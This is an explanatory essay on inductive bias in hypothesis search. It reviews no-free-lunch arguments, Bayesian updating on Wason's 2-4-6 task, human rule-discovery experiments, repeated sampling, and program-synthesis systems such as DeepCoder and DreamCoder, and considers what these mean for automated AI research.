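# Inductive biases in AI hypothesis generation and the reliability of automated research

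## Why every search for an explanation needs a prior, and how a prior can mislead

Inductive reasoning means inferring a general rule from particular cases. A doctor infers a disease from symptoms, and a computer program can infer the function that produced a list of examples. Many rules fit any finite set of cases, so a person or machine has to favour some of them over others. In machine learning, an inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits equally well.

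This subject now matters in practice because AI systems do research. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People use it to answer questions, write code and suggest ideas. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can execute code, read the result and choose a next step. Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. When agents do this research, the explanations they propose first shape the experiments they run, and any explanation they never propose goes untested.

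### Why data never settle the rule

A program that turns the list [5, 9] into [9, 5] might be reversing the list, sorting it from high to low, or swapping the first and last items. A second example, from *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), turns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] into [5, 2, 3, 4, 1]. This rules out reversing and sorting, but "swap the first and last items, unless the list has more than a hundred items" fits both examples as well as the plain swap does, and so does any variant whose exception doesn't apply to either list.

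*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a function that takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Each of the 16 unseen inputs could map to any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data perfectly. For the input 0, exactly one nineteenth of these functions return 0, one nineteenth return 1, and so on up to 18.

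Most people would still guess that the function returns its input unchanged. But the function that returns the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 also fits all three observations, and it returns 9 for an input of 0. A preference for small families of functions cannot decide between the two, because each belongs to a family of just 361 similar functions. This is Ebtekar and colleagues' answer to the objection that the second function was made up to fit the data. Our sense that one family is natural and the other contrived is itself a bias that does not come from the three observations.

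A learner might try to stay neutral by giving every function the same prior, which is the weight a searcher gives each hypothesis before seeing the data at hand. The three observations then rule out a vast number of functions and leave equal weight on the rest. The learner's probability for each possible output at 0 is still 1/19, and its predictions for other unobserved inputs are no better than before.

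Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience alone cannot supply the bias. If we prefer the kinds of rule that worked on earlier problems, the same counting argument applies, because those problems are also a finite set of data and fit any number of patterns about what the next problem will be. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution in which each creature computes one fixed function and dies when it gets a day's input wrong. If the first population is an even sample of all possible functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

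Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems, and they are easy to overinterpret. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) objects that they weight all conceivable learning situations equally, an unmotivated assumption that nearly amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The objection leaves intact the more modest lesson that any procedure working from data alone must have some inductive bias. Gordon and DesJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, likewise point out that one learner can still beat another on a particular distribution of problems. A bias is therefore good or bad only relative to the problems that actually arise.

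Simplicity is the traditional candidate for a good bias, but it depends on the language in which the rules are written, and with a suitable choice of language almost any preference becomes a preference for the simple. Ebtekar and colleagues instead propose accessibility, which favours methods that a searcher can reach from where it stands, either because they are short or because they are already established. Accessibility is close to the bias that matters most for AI research, a preference for familiar operations. These are building blocks of hypotheses, such as adding, sorting, "or" or a standard training method, that the searcher has met often and so proposes early. Starting with them is sensible when new problems resemble old ones, but can do real damage when they don't. As *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) notes, at least one of the rules that fit the data will get every new case wrong,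 and a bias towards that rule is arguably no better than no bias, and may be worse.

### Three ways to miss the right rule

The hypothesis space is the set of rules or explanations that a searcher could in principle state, and the right one may lie outside it. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, describe a program that has to learn when a certain method for solving integrals will work. The method works on odd powers of the cosine, but the program's language, which has terms for "real number" and "integer", has none for "odd integer". Given that the method succeeds on the fifth and seventh powers and fails on another, the program cannot write a description that fits all three cases. Utgoff and Mitchell treat this as a useful sign that the language needs a new term.

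A learner does not always get a signal that its prior is misleading. In an example from Gordon and DesJardins, a learner sees a small blue cube stay put on a table and a small red sphere roll off. If it describes blocks by size and colour, it can conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. This rule fits both observations, but it wrongly predicts that a small blue sphere will stay put.

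A searcher can also miss a rule that is in its hypothesis space because it rarely proposes that rule. Gordon and DesJardins distinguish the bias that determines which hypotheses a learner can express from the bias that determines the order in which it considers them. The order would hardly matter with unlimited time, but a searcher with a deadline may not reach the right rule, and the practical result is then much the same as if it couldn't express the rule.

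The remaining possibility is that the searcher proposes the rule but ranks it low because it finds the rule implausible. From the outside this looks like the previous case, since either way the searcher gives some other answer. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010), in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, consider a learner that draws a handful of candidate hypotheses and then weighs only those, correctly, against the data. They show mathematically that this learner behaves approximately like an ideal reasoner whose prior is proportional to p(h) × q(h), where p(h) is how plausible the learner finds hypothesis h in advance and q(h) is the chance that it thinks of h at all. Anyone who infers the learner's prior from its answers therefore recovers only this product, and can't tell whether the learner finds a rule implausible or seldom thinks of it.

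Bonawitz and Griffiths separated the factors in an experiment with 40 undergraduates. The students watched blocks light each other up. The hidden rule was that the blocks had an order of strength, and stronger blocks lit weaker ones. Beforehand, half the students had read a story in which children's heights predicted who would win a playground game, and the other half had read the same story with shirt colour in place of height. In the height group, 65% stated the right rule, compared with 35% in the colour group. Everyone then rated four candidate explanations from 1 to 7. The two groups gave the right one nearly the same score (5.3 and 5.6), well above the wrong ones. The story had changed which rule came to mind, with little effect on how plausible students found the right one.

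The gap between 65% and 35% in this small study falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058), but the students who had read about height were also clearly better at predicting which blocks would light. The pattern also appears in other research. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016) start from the observation that people reason close to the ideal when they are given candidate hypotheses, but stray from it systematically when they must come up with their own. They propose that people generate only a few hypotheses because their time and mental effort are limited.

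### Bayes' rule and the triple 2-4-6

A low ranking is the easier fault to repair, because evidence can overturn it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. For two hypotheses H1 and H2 and a piece of evidence e, its odds form is:

P(H1 | e) / P(H2 | e) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(e | H1) / P(e | H2)

The left side is the odds after the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* summarizes the equation as prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds.

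Suppose a searcher knows that the triple 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and can ask whether other triples fit it too, as in an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The searcher is considering two rules, "even numbers rising by two" and "any rising numbers", and puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favor of the first.

The searcher asks about 8-10-12, and the answer is yes. The answer was certain to be yes under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1/1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Asking about 20-22-24 and 100-102-104 would also leave the odds unchanged, even though a string of yeses may feel reassuring.

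The searcher next tests 1-2-3, and the answer is again yes. That answer was certain under "any rising numbers" and impossible under "even numbers rising by two", the searcher's favourite rule. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0/1, and the odds on the favourite rule fall to zero, as they would have even from a million to one. Real experiments are seldom free of error. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, the likelihood ratio would be 0.01/0.99, or 1/99, and the odds would move from 9 to 1 in favour of the favourite rule to 11 to 1 against it, which is still a large change for a single question.

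The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. This fits the example, where the yes to 8-10-12 was useless only because both rules on the list allowed it. If the list had included "numbers below seven", the same answer would have eliminated that rule.

The calculation can also only compare rules that are on the list. After the yes to 1-2-3, the searcher is certain that the rule is "any rising numbers". Yet "the last number is the largest" fits 2-4-6, 8-10-12 and 1-2-3 equally well. Asking about 3-1-5 would distinguish the two rules, but the searcher has no reason to ask. The arithmetic was right, and the searcher became certain only because they had thought of just two rules.

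### How far repeated guessing helps

An obvious remedy is to make more guesses. Many AI systems pair a generator, which proposes hypotheses, with a checker, which tests each one, for instance by running a candidate program on known examples. Each guess takes little computation, so the generator can produce dozens or thousands.

If the generator proposes the right rule with probability p on each draw, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p. When the draws are independent, k of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that the rule appears at least once is therefore

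1 − (1 − p)^k

*Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) gives this derivation and adds that discarding duplicates afterwards makes no difference, since the only thing that matters is whether a correct candidate appeared. If the generator proposes a rule one time in twenty (p = 0.05), the rule has about a 96% chance of appearing in 64 draws. A rule proposed one time in a thousand (p = 0.001) has about a 6% chance, and would need more than 3,200 draws to reach 96%.

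Researchers who test code-writing models call this quantity pass@k, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that it depends on each attempt being an independent draw. In practice, attempts may repeat each other far more than independent draws would. With the randomness in its sampling switched off, a model usually produces the same answer every time, so 64 draws find no more than one would. Draws can also be made to repeat each other less than independent draws would. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (Helcig and Jaggi, 2026) proves that this adds less than 37 percentage points to the chance of a hit, as long as the probabilities for each individual draw stay the same. For a rare rule the gain is tiny. If each draw has a one in a thousand chance of finding the rule, 64 draws produce 0.064 hits on average, so no way of spreading them out can raise the chance of a hit above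 6.4%. Finding such a rule reliably without thousands of draws requires making the generator more likely to propose it.

Helcig and Jaggi observe that the accuracy of any method for choosing from a pool of candidate answers is at most the probability that the pool contains a correct one. Even a perfect checker can only reach this limit, so a better checker can't make up for a pool that lacks a correct answer.

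The same arithmetic can affect how a model learns. A common way to train language models is to sample several attempts at a problem, check them automatically and reinforce the correct ones. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that when a model has a 1% chance of a correct solution on each attempt, 92.3% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps narrowing what the model tends to produce. Zhou argues that the model can lose rare correct solutions this way even as its first attempts improve on average.

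### Proposing, testing and revising

Bias can enter at other points too, and loose vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective* (Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, 1983) reviewed earlier research and found that psychologists had used "confirmation bias" to describe several distinct phenomena. A more careful division starts from the psychologist David Klahr's account of scientific discovery as a search through two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. A searcher proposes hypotheses from the first space, picks experiments from the second, and revises its beliefs based on the results.

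In the 2-4-6 example, a searcher who never thinks of "any rising numbers" fails at proposing hypotheses. One who has thought of it but asks only about triples like 8-10-12 fails at testing, and the odds will stay at 9 to 1 however many such triples they ask about. One who learns that 1-2-3 fits the rule but still believes the numbers must be even fails at revising.

All three searchers may end up announcing the same wrong rule. Revising is especially hard to judge from the outside, because giving up one rule usually means proposing another. A searcher who accepts that 1-2-3 refutes the first guess, but keeps proposing rules about even numbers because they cannot think of any other kind of rule, will look stubborn. One way to tell the difference is to state the right rule and see whether the searcher recognises it, as Bonawitz and Griffiths did with their students.

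## How people search for hidden rules

Someone who announces a wrong rule in the 2-4-6 puzzle may have made a mistake in proposing, testing or revising hypotheses. Wason, who devised the puzzle, mainly blamed testing. Psychologists came to treat his result as the standard demonstration of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. Later experiments suggested that which rules come to mind plays a larger role than Wason had thought.

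### Wason's experiment

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, showed 29 psychology undergraduates the triple 2-4-6 and told them that it fitted a simple rule relating three numbers. The rule, which the students had to discover, was "three numbers in increasing order". They wrote down other triples, each with a reason for choosing it, and learned after each one whether it fitted. Wason told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. Students who announced a wrong rule continued until they found the right one, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

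Six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Another 22 began with a wrong rule, most often "increasing in intervals of two", and one never announced anything. Ten of the 22 were right at their second announcement, and 21 of the 29 students found the rule in the end, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the task for language models. So most of the students could find the rule, but few discovered without help that their first answer was wrong. Wason thought this mattered because "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences".

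The students who went wrong also tried fewer triples before their first announcement, an average of 3.7 compared with 8 for the six who were right. In 18 of the 22 cases, the reason a student gave for the first triple was at least part of the announced rule.

Psychologists distinguish a positive test, which tries a case that should fit the rule if the current hypothesis is true, from a negative test, which tries a case that should not. The incompatible-to-compatible ratio (I:C) is the number of negative tests divided by the number of positive ones. Wason reported a mean ratio of 1.79 for the six students whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first was wrong. Fifteen of those 22 ran no negative tests before announcing a rule. Among students who announced a second rule, the ratio was 0.50 for those who were right and 0.19 for those who were wrong again, a difference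 just short of statistical significance.

Wason's count differed slightly from the modern one because he compared each reason a student gave with every triple from then on. One of the six successful students tried 8-10-12 as "even numbers increasing in two's", then 2-6-10 as "even numbers increasing in four's", and eventually 1-17-23 as "ascending numbers". Each triple fits the reason written next to it, and the later ones count as incompatible only because they conflict with earlier reasons. A high ratio can therefore come from someone who sets out to refute a rule or from someone who keeps thinking of new ones.

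The unsuccessful records raise a similar doubt. A 19-year-old student began with triples rising by two and announced that rule. Told it was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. Her next rule was that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, then "adding a number, always the same one". These rules are almost the same idea in different words. She then tried 1-4-9, her first triple with uneven gaps, and found the answer. Wason suspected that such students had reworded their rule and believed they had changed it. For most of the session, this student seems to have had nothing to propose except equal spacing, though she did not cling to any particular wording of it.

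Wason did not think this was an excuse. He argued that people can refute a rule without having another to replace it. A student who believes the rule is "increasing by two" only has to try a triple that breaks it, such as 2-4-7. This is logically correct, but later experimenters directly tested whether people can readily do it.

### When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that psychologists had confused testing cases you expect not to fit the rule with testing cases that are likely to prove you wrong. The two coincide in Wason's task but may not elsewhere, because a positive test, where you expect the case to fit, can also refute a hypothesis. If you believe the rule is "increasing by two" and 1-3-5 turns out not to fit, your hypothesis is wrong.

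The tests that can refute a hypothesis depend on how the set of cases it covers relates to the set the true rule covers. The two sets can be related in five ways, shown here for the hypothesis "increasing by two".

| Hypothesis compared with the true rule | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower, and wholly inside it | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 fits |
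| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 does not fit | Yes: 4-6-2 fits |
| Broader, and wholly containing it | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 does not fit | No |
| No cases in common | Decreasing numbers | Yes, every time | Yes: 6-4-2 fits |
| Identical | Increasing by two | No | No |

A searcher can't know which row applies without knowing the true rule. But it is still possible to work out which kind of test is the better bet. Let p(t) be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, p(h) the share that fit the hypothesis, and b the share that fit both. For a case picked at random from those that fit the hypothesis, or from those that don't, the chances of a refutation are:

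P(refutation | positive test) = (p(h) − b) / p(h)

P(refutation | negative test) = (p(t) − b) / (1 − p(h))

Klayman and Ha then assume that the hypothesis is about the right size, so that p(h) and p(t) both equal some share p. The top line of each fraction is now p − b. As long as the hypothesis is wrong, p − b is above zero, and dividing one chance by the other gives:

P(refutation | positive test) / P(refutation | negative test) = (1 − p) / p

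This is greater than 1 whenever p is less than one half. So when a hypothesis covers as many cases as the true rule, and the rule holds in a minority of cases, a positive test is more likely than a negative test to refute the hypothesis.

Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory about who is at risk also picks out 100 people, 60 of whom have it. Examining a random member of this risk group has a 40% chance of finding a healthy person, which would show that the theory is wrong. Examining a random person outside the group has only about a 4% chance (40 in 900) of finding a patient the theory missed. The doctor could also check whether people known to have the disease belong to the risk group. Forty of the 100 don't, so each check is nine times as likely to find a missed patient as examining someone outside the group. Klayman and Ha count this as positive testing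 too, but Wason's students could barely use it because they began with a single known case.

Klayman and Ha argue that most properties people investigate are rare, meaning that they hold for less than half of all cases. If a property were more common than that, people would probably ask about the exceptions instead. Which cases to check also depends on which mistake is worse. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people has good reason to check on the candidates who looked competent. With a dangerous infection, the worse mistake is to miss a case, so the doctor should look again at people who seemed healthy.

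Wason's task doesn't meet the assumption about size. Of all triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, about 16% are in increasing order, but fewer than 0.01% increase by two. The true rule covers a minority of cases, as in the disease example, yet no positive test of "increasing by two" can fail, because every triple that increases by two is also in increasing order. A negative test picked at random would refute the hypothesis about one time in six. Wason chose his example to lead people to hypotheses that were too narrow, and although positive testing is a sensible habit, it goes badly wrong with such hypotheses.

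The same habit works better when the relation between the sets changes. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) describes an experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which the rule was "decreasing numbers" and participants were given 2-4-6 as a triple that broke it. They often guessed "ascending odd numbers" and tried triples such as 3-5-7, which failed. Compared with people given 2-4-6 as a triple that fitted, they tried almost twice as many triples before first announcing a rule and received more than four times as many negative answers. More than half got the rule right on their first announcement, compared with about 20% in the usual version of the task.

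The narrow guesses may also be reasonable. An experimenter who offers 2-4-6 when they could have offered 3-17-40 seems to be hinting that the pattern in the numbers matters. Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, cite an experiment by Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens in which people were less likely to guess too narrowly when they were led to believe that the regularities in the example had arisen by chance.

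### Looking for two rules at once

*When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, recounts a series of experiments from 1980 in which Ryan Tweney and colleagues tested whether telling people to try to refute their hypotheses would help. The instructions led people to try more disconfirming triples, but no more people solved the problem, which suggests that they weren't failing only because they didn't attempt refutation. Teaching people to consider several hypotheses didn't help either.

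Tweney's team then reworded the task, telling people that every triple was either "DAX" or "MED" and asking for the rule behind each. DAX triples were those in increasing order, such as 2-4-6, and MED triples were all the rest. The experimenter answered "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", which carries the same information. This time 60% announced the correct DAX rule on their first try. According to Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, the team made this change because people may dismiss a triple that doesn't fit as wrong, and so learn little from it. If it is labelled MED, the same triple is evidence about a rule they are trying to find.

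The people looking for two rules made fewer disconfirming tests than those told to disconfirm. They may have kept testing positively, but with a second hypothesis to test. Someone who thinks that DAX means "rising in equal steps" might suppose that MED means "rising in unequal steps" and try 2-4-7, expecting to hear "MED". The answer, "DAX", shows that both guesses are wrong. In 1987, Gorman, Stafford and Gorman found an even larger gap on a harder version of the task, which 88% of people solved when looking for two rules, compared with 21% when looking for one.

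The improvement has held up well, but researchers still dispute its cause. In an earlier experiment by Gale and Ball, it persisted when the two rules were not complementary, which is evidence against the explanation that it comes from searching for exactly complementary rules. Gale and Ball think people improve because they see a triple that differs from 2-4-6 in the relevant respect. In their 2005 experiment, 43 students looked for both rules, tried exactly ten triples each and had one guess. Seventeen of the 23 students who saw 6-4-2 as an example of MED found the DAX rule, compared with 4 of the 20 who saw 4-4-4. The 4-4-4 group did no better than people usually do with one rule, and some of them concluded that DAX meant "three different numbers".

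An example like 6-4-2 nearly reveals the rule, and 4-4-4 may have misled students, so the comparison doesn't settle how the ordinary two-rule version works. The triples students tried are more informative. None of the ten students who never tried a descending triple found the rule, while 21 of the 33 who tried one did. Successful and unsuccessful students each tried about seven types of triple, so variety was of little use unless it included a descending one.

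People can also learn to find that dimension for themselves. Branchini and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 people to three groups and gave them up to three guesses each at the standard one-rule puzzle. One group learned to list the properties of an example, write down the opposite of each, and use the opposites to make new triples. A second group listed only the properties, and a third had no training. The first group's success rate was 78%, compared with 38% for the second and 37% for the third. The training used shapes, so it gave no hint about ascending numbers. People who had learned about opposites tried fewer triples before each guess than the untrained group, and were much more likely to try a descending one.

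Wason was therefore right that a single well-chosen triple would have been enough, but people seem to need a specific alternative in mind before they choose it. Simply trying to refute a hypothesis doesn't supply that alternative, and in complicated problems it may do harm. Garavan and colleagues asked 20 science students to work out the laws of motion in a simulated universe by firing particles at objects. Those told to generate several hypotheses and try to falsify them did significantly worse than the others. The study was small, but its result fits an earlier study with a similar universe, in which the few people who readily dropped their hypotheses when they met contrary evidence ended up further from the laws than they had started.

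### What comes to mind first

In an experiment by Kevin Dunbar (1993), which Garavan and colleagues also describe, 20 people had to work out how some genes control others. They had first learned about genes that switch other genes on, but the mechanism they had to discover worked by inhibition. By the end, 13 still believed in activation and three more kept parts of the idea. The results that didn't fit activation first appeared in tests people had designed to confirm it, so positive testing wasn't the obstacle. Those who found the answer had set themselves the goal of explaining these results, while the rest stretched the activation theory to cover them.

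Habits of this kind can form within minutes. Abraham Luchins (1942), in *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, asked people to measure out a quantity of water using three jars of fixed sizes. With jars A, B and C holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling B and pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems with the same solution, B − A − 2C, Luchins gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method works here too (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling A and pouring off enough to fill C once (23 − 3 = 20). Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while people who hadn't done them nearly always saw the short one.

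So far the habit adds only a little extra pouring, and it saves the effort of looking for a new method. It becomes a bigger problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The familiar method now gives 42, and many of the practised solvers failed the problem, although the solution is just 28 − 3. Luchins found that getting people to write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems helped some of them notice the short method.

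People bring other preferences with them to the laboratory. In a function-learning experiment, a person sees one quantity, such as the length of a bar, predicts another, and then sees the correct value. People usually learn rising straight lines most easily. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) revealed this preference in *Iterated Learning* by training one person on a function, then using that person's test answers as the training examples for the next, and so on through chains of nine people. Some chains started from a rising line, and others from a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs of values. Most chains ended at a rising straight line, often after only a few learners.

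The mathematics shows why a chain like this can reveal a prior. Suppose each learner sees data d, picks a hypothesis h′ with its posterior probability P(h′ | d), and produces data for the next learner from it. If the probability that the previous learner holds hypothesis h is equal to the prior P(h), the probability that the next one picks h′ is:

Σ_d P(h′ | d) Σ_h P(d | h) P(h) = Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′)

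Once the hypotheses in the chain are distributed according to the prior, they therefore stay that way. If every hypothesis also has some chance of leading to every other, their distribution approaches the prior from any starting point.

Suppose each learner in a chain chooses between two hypotheses, a rising line with a prior of 80% and a falling line with a prior of 20%, and the data favor the teacher's own hypothesis 70% of the time. If the chain begins with a falling line, the next learner still has a 71% chance of choosing a rising one. The chance is 79% for the learner after that, and it then settles at 80%, the same as the prior. Each person responds sensibly to the data, but the starting function soon has almost no effect on which line learners choose.

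This depends on learners choosing hypotheses in proportion to their probability. If they always chose the most probable one, every learner in the example would pick the rising line, and the chain would make an 80% preference look like certainty. A chain also can't separate the two factors that Bonawitz and Griffiths distinguished, so the rising lines don't show whether people find curves implausible or seldom think of them.

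The same uncertainty affects the comparison between adults and children in *When Children Are Better (or at Least More Open-Minded) Learners Than Adults* (Lucas, Bridgers, Griffiths and Gopnik, 2014). The study used a machine that certain objects, called "blickets", could activate. Adults tend to assume an "or" rule, under which any one blicket is enough. Some participants first saw evidence for an "and" rule, in which three objects each did nothing alone but one pair of them activated the machine. Participants then saw new objects. D did nothing in three attempts, E did nothing, and D and F together activated the machine twice. Under an "or" rule, F is a blicket and D is not, whereas under an "and" rule both must be blickets.

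After seeing the same evidence for an "and" rule, four- and five-year-olds tended to say that D and F were both blickets, while undergraduates were much more inclined to pick F alone. The adults' habit is reasonable, since most causes they meet, such as light switches and door keys, work on their own. But it left them worse than the preschoolers at learning this rule. Researchers have since given versions of this task to language models. Gopnik and colleagues found in 2017 that the way flexibility changes with age depends on the task. On a physical task of this kind, it fell from the preschool years to adulthood, but on a similar task about people's behaviour, preschoolers and adolescents were the most flexible learners.

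## Program synthesis: what a preference for known operations saves and costs

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, often a handful of input-output examples. The program corresponds to the hidden rule. The preference for some operations over others can be a list of numbers that an engineer can read and change, whereas psychologists can only estimate how strongly an adult prefers an "or" rule to an "and" rule. Engineers can therefore count how much work a preference for familiar operations saves when it suits the problem, and how much it adds when it doesn't.

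### Searching from the most probable program down

A small language might have 34 operations on lists of numbers, such as sorting, reversing and doubling. If every program is a chain of exactly five operations, there are 34^5 possible programs, or about 45 million. A searcher with no preference among them might have to try nearly all of them on the examples before reaching the right one.

Now give each operation a probability. Four familiar operations get 0.2 each, and the other 30 share the remaining 0.2 unequally. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its five operations:

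P(program) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The searcher tries programs from most to least probable and stops at the first one that fits every example. If the right program has probability p, at most 1/p programs can be at least that probable, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. So the searcher reaches the right program within the first 1/p candidates.

A program made of five familiar operations has a probability of 0.2^5, or 0.00032, which puts it within the first 3,125 candidates. Replacing one of the five with a rare operation of probability 0.001 multiplies this bound by 200, to 625,000, even though the program is the same length. That is still far below 45 million, so the preference still helps. With two rare operations the bound is 125 million, which is more than the number of programs in the language, so the preference is no longer guaranteed to shorten the search.

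Real programming languages allow programs of different lengths, and the probabilities apply to the grammar rules used to build them. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) describes a text-editing problem whose solution has 19 parts. A search from shorter to longer programs must try about 4 million candidates to be sure of reaching the solution, and it did not find it in 20 minutes. With a grammar that favours the solution's operations, the solution is among the first 130,000 candidates.

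Some systems draw programs at random instead of listing them in order, and these can waste time by drawing the same familiar programs repeatedly. Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, introduce a method called SQRT Sampling, which draws each program in proportion to the square root of its probability. If D(x) is the probability that x is the right program and q(x) is the chance of drawing it, the average number of draws needed is

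Σ D(x) / q(x)

and this is smallest when q(x) is proportional to √D(x). Suppose program A is right with probability 99% and program B with probability 1%. A searcher that draws them at those rates needs 100 draws on average to find B when B is right. Square roots raise B's share of the draws to about 9%, which cuts the wait to 11 draws, while the wait for A barely changes (1.1 draws instead of 1.01). A random searcher should therefore propose unusual programs more often than it expects them to be right.

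### Taking the probabilities from published equations

The simplest way to set the probabilities is to count what people have used before. Guimerà and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian machine scientist*, did this to find formulas that explain scientific measurements. They collected 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia and chose a prior under which each operation appears about as often as it does in the collection. Their system moves from formula to formula by random changes, spending most time on those with a high probability given the prior and the data. In a test on artificial data, it recovered the formula that had generated the data, while rival systems failed to do so.

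Every formula the system can build keeps some probability, so enough data can overturn the preference. Suppose a familiar formula starts out 1,000 times as probable as an unusual one, and each measurement is on average 1.2 times as probable under the unusual one. After 38 measurements, the unusual formula is the more probable of the two.

That calculation assumes that the search has reached the unusual formula, which a run of limited length may not do. The ordered search shows this problem more clearly. More examples eliminate wrong programs that happened to fit the earlier ones, but they don't move the right program up the list. If it was the 600,000th candidate with three examples, it is still the 600,000th with thirty.

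### Guessing the operations from the examples

A searcher can do better by changing its search order to suit each problem. Suppose the input is [-17, -3, 4, 11, 0, -5, -9, 13, 6, 6, -8, 11] and the output is [-12, -20, -32, -36, -68]. The output numbers are all negative, divisible by four and in decreasing order, and each is a multiple of a number in the input. These are clues to the program, which keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the result.

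Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, trained a neural network to pick up such clues. They first enumerated programs in a language with 34 functions, discarded those with a shorter equivalent, and ran the rest to produce examples. The network learned to predict from a set of examples the probability that each function appears in the program.

One of their search methods, "sort and add", first tries programs that use only the functions the network ranks as most probable. If none fits, it adds the next most probable function and starts again. Balog and colleagues assume for simplicity that searching for a program of length T with C functions takes time proportional to C^T. For a program of length five, a search with six functions then takes 6^5 steps, or 7,776. If the program needs the function that the network ranked last, the final round alone takes 45 million steps. A bad prediction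 can make the search thousands of times slower, but the search does eventually include the needed function.

This search needed a time limit of 27 milliseconds per problem to solve 60% of 500 test programs of length three. Without the network, it needed 861 milliseconds. The version without the network already ordered the functions by how common they were overall, so the roughly thirtyfold gain came from adapting the order to the examples.

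The network sped up the search more on the easier part of the test. It made the search 62 times faster for the quickest 20% of problems. With a simpler method that always keeps every function available, the speedup fell from 15 times for the quickest 20% to 3 times for the quickest 60%. The network's guesses were presumably less useful on many of the slower problems.

The network also helped with programs longer than those it had trained on, which Balog and colleagues attribute partly to the search's ability to add functions the network had missed. Reordering the search couldn't help with problems whose solutions lay outside the language. The language had no general loops, for example, and couldn't express the solutions to many programming-competition problems.

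### Adding routines to the language

DreamCoder, a system by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), changes the language itself. It works on a set of problems in repeated cycles of three phases:

1. In the waking phase it tries to solve the problems by testing programs in decreasing order of probability, with a neural network supplying the probabilities for each problem.
2. In the abstraction phase it rewrites the programs it has found to expose the parts they share, and adds a shared part to its library as a new operation if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.
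3. In the dreaming phase it retrains the network, half on problems it has already solved and half on "fantasies", which are problems made by running random programs from the current library.

Each new routine can use earlier ones. On problems about lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then write a sorting program with five function calls, which takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The same program written in the original operations needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it. DreamCoder found the short version in under ten minutes.

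Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a program-synthesis competition within ten minutes, and this rose to 79.6% afterwards. After building up routines for vectors, it also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data.

A library has a price for problems that don't use it. Ellis and colleagues note that the difficulty of the search is roughly

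breadth^depth

where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of operations with a high probability at each step. New routines make some programs shorter but give the search more to choose from. Suppose a library grows from 20 operations to 40, all equally probable. A program that shrinks from ten calls to five now costs 40^5 steps (about 100 million) instead of 20^10 (about 10 trillion), a saving of 100,000 times. A program that needed five of the original operations and can't use any new ones goes from 20^5 steps (3.2 million) to the same 100 million, so it has become 32 times harder to find.

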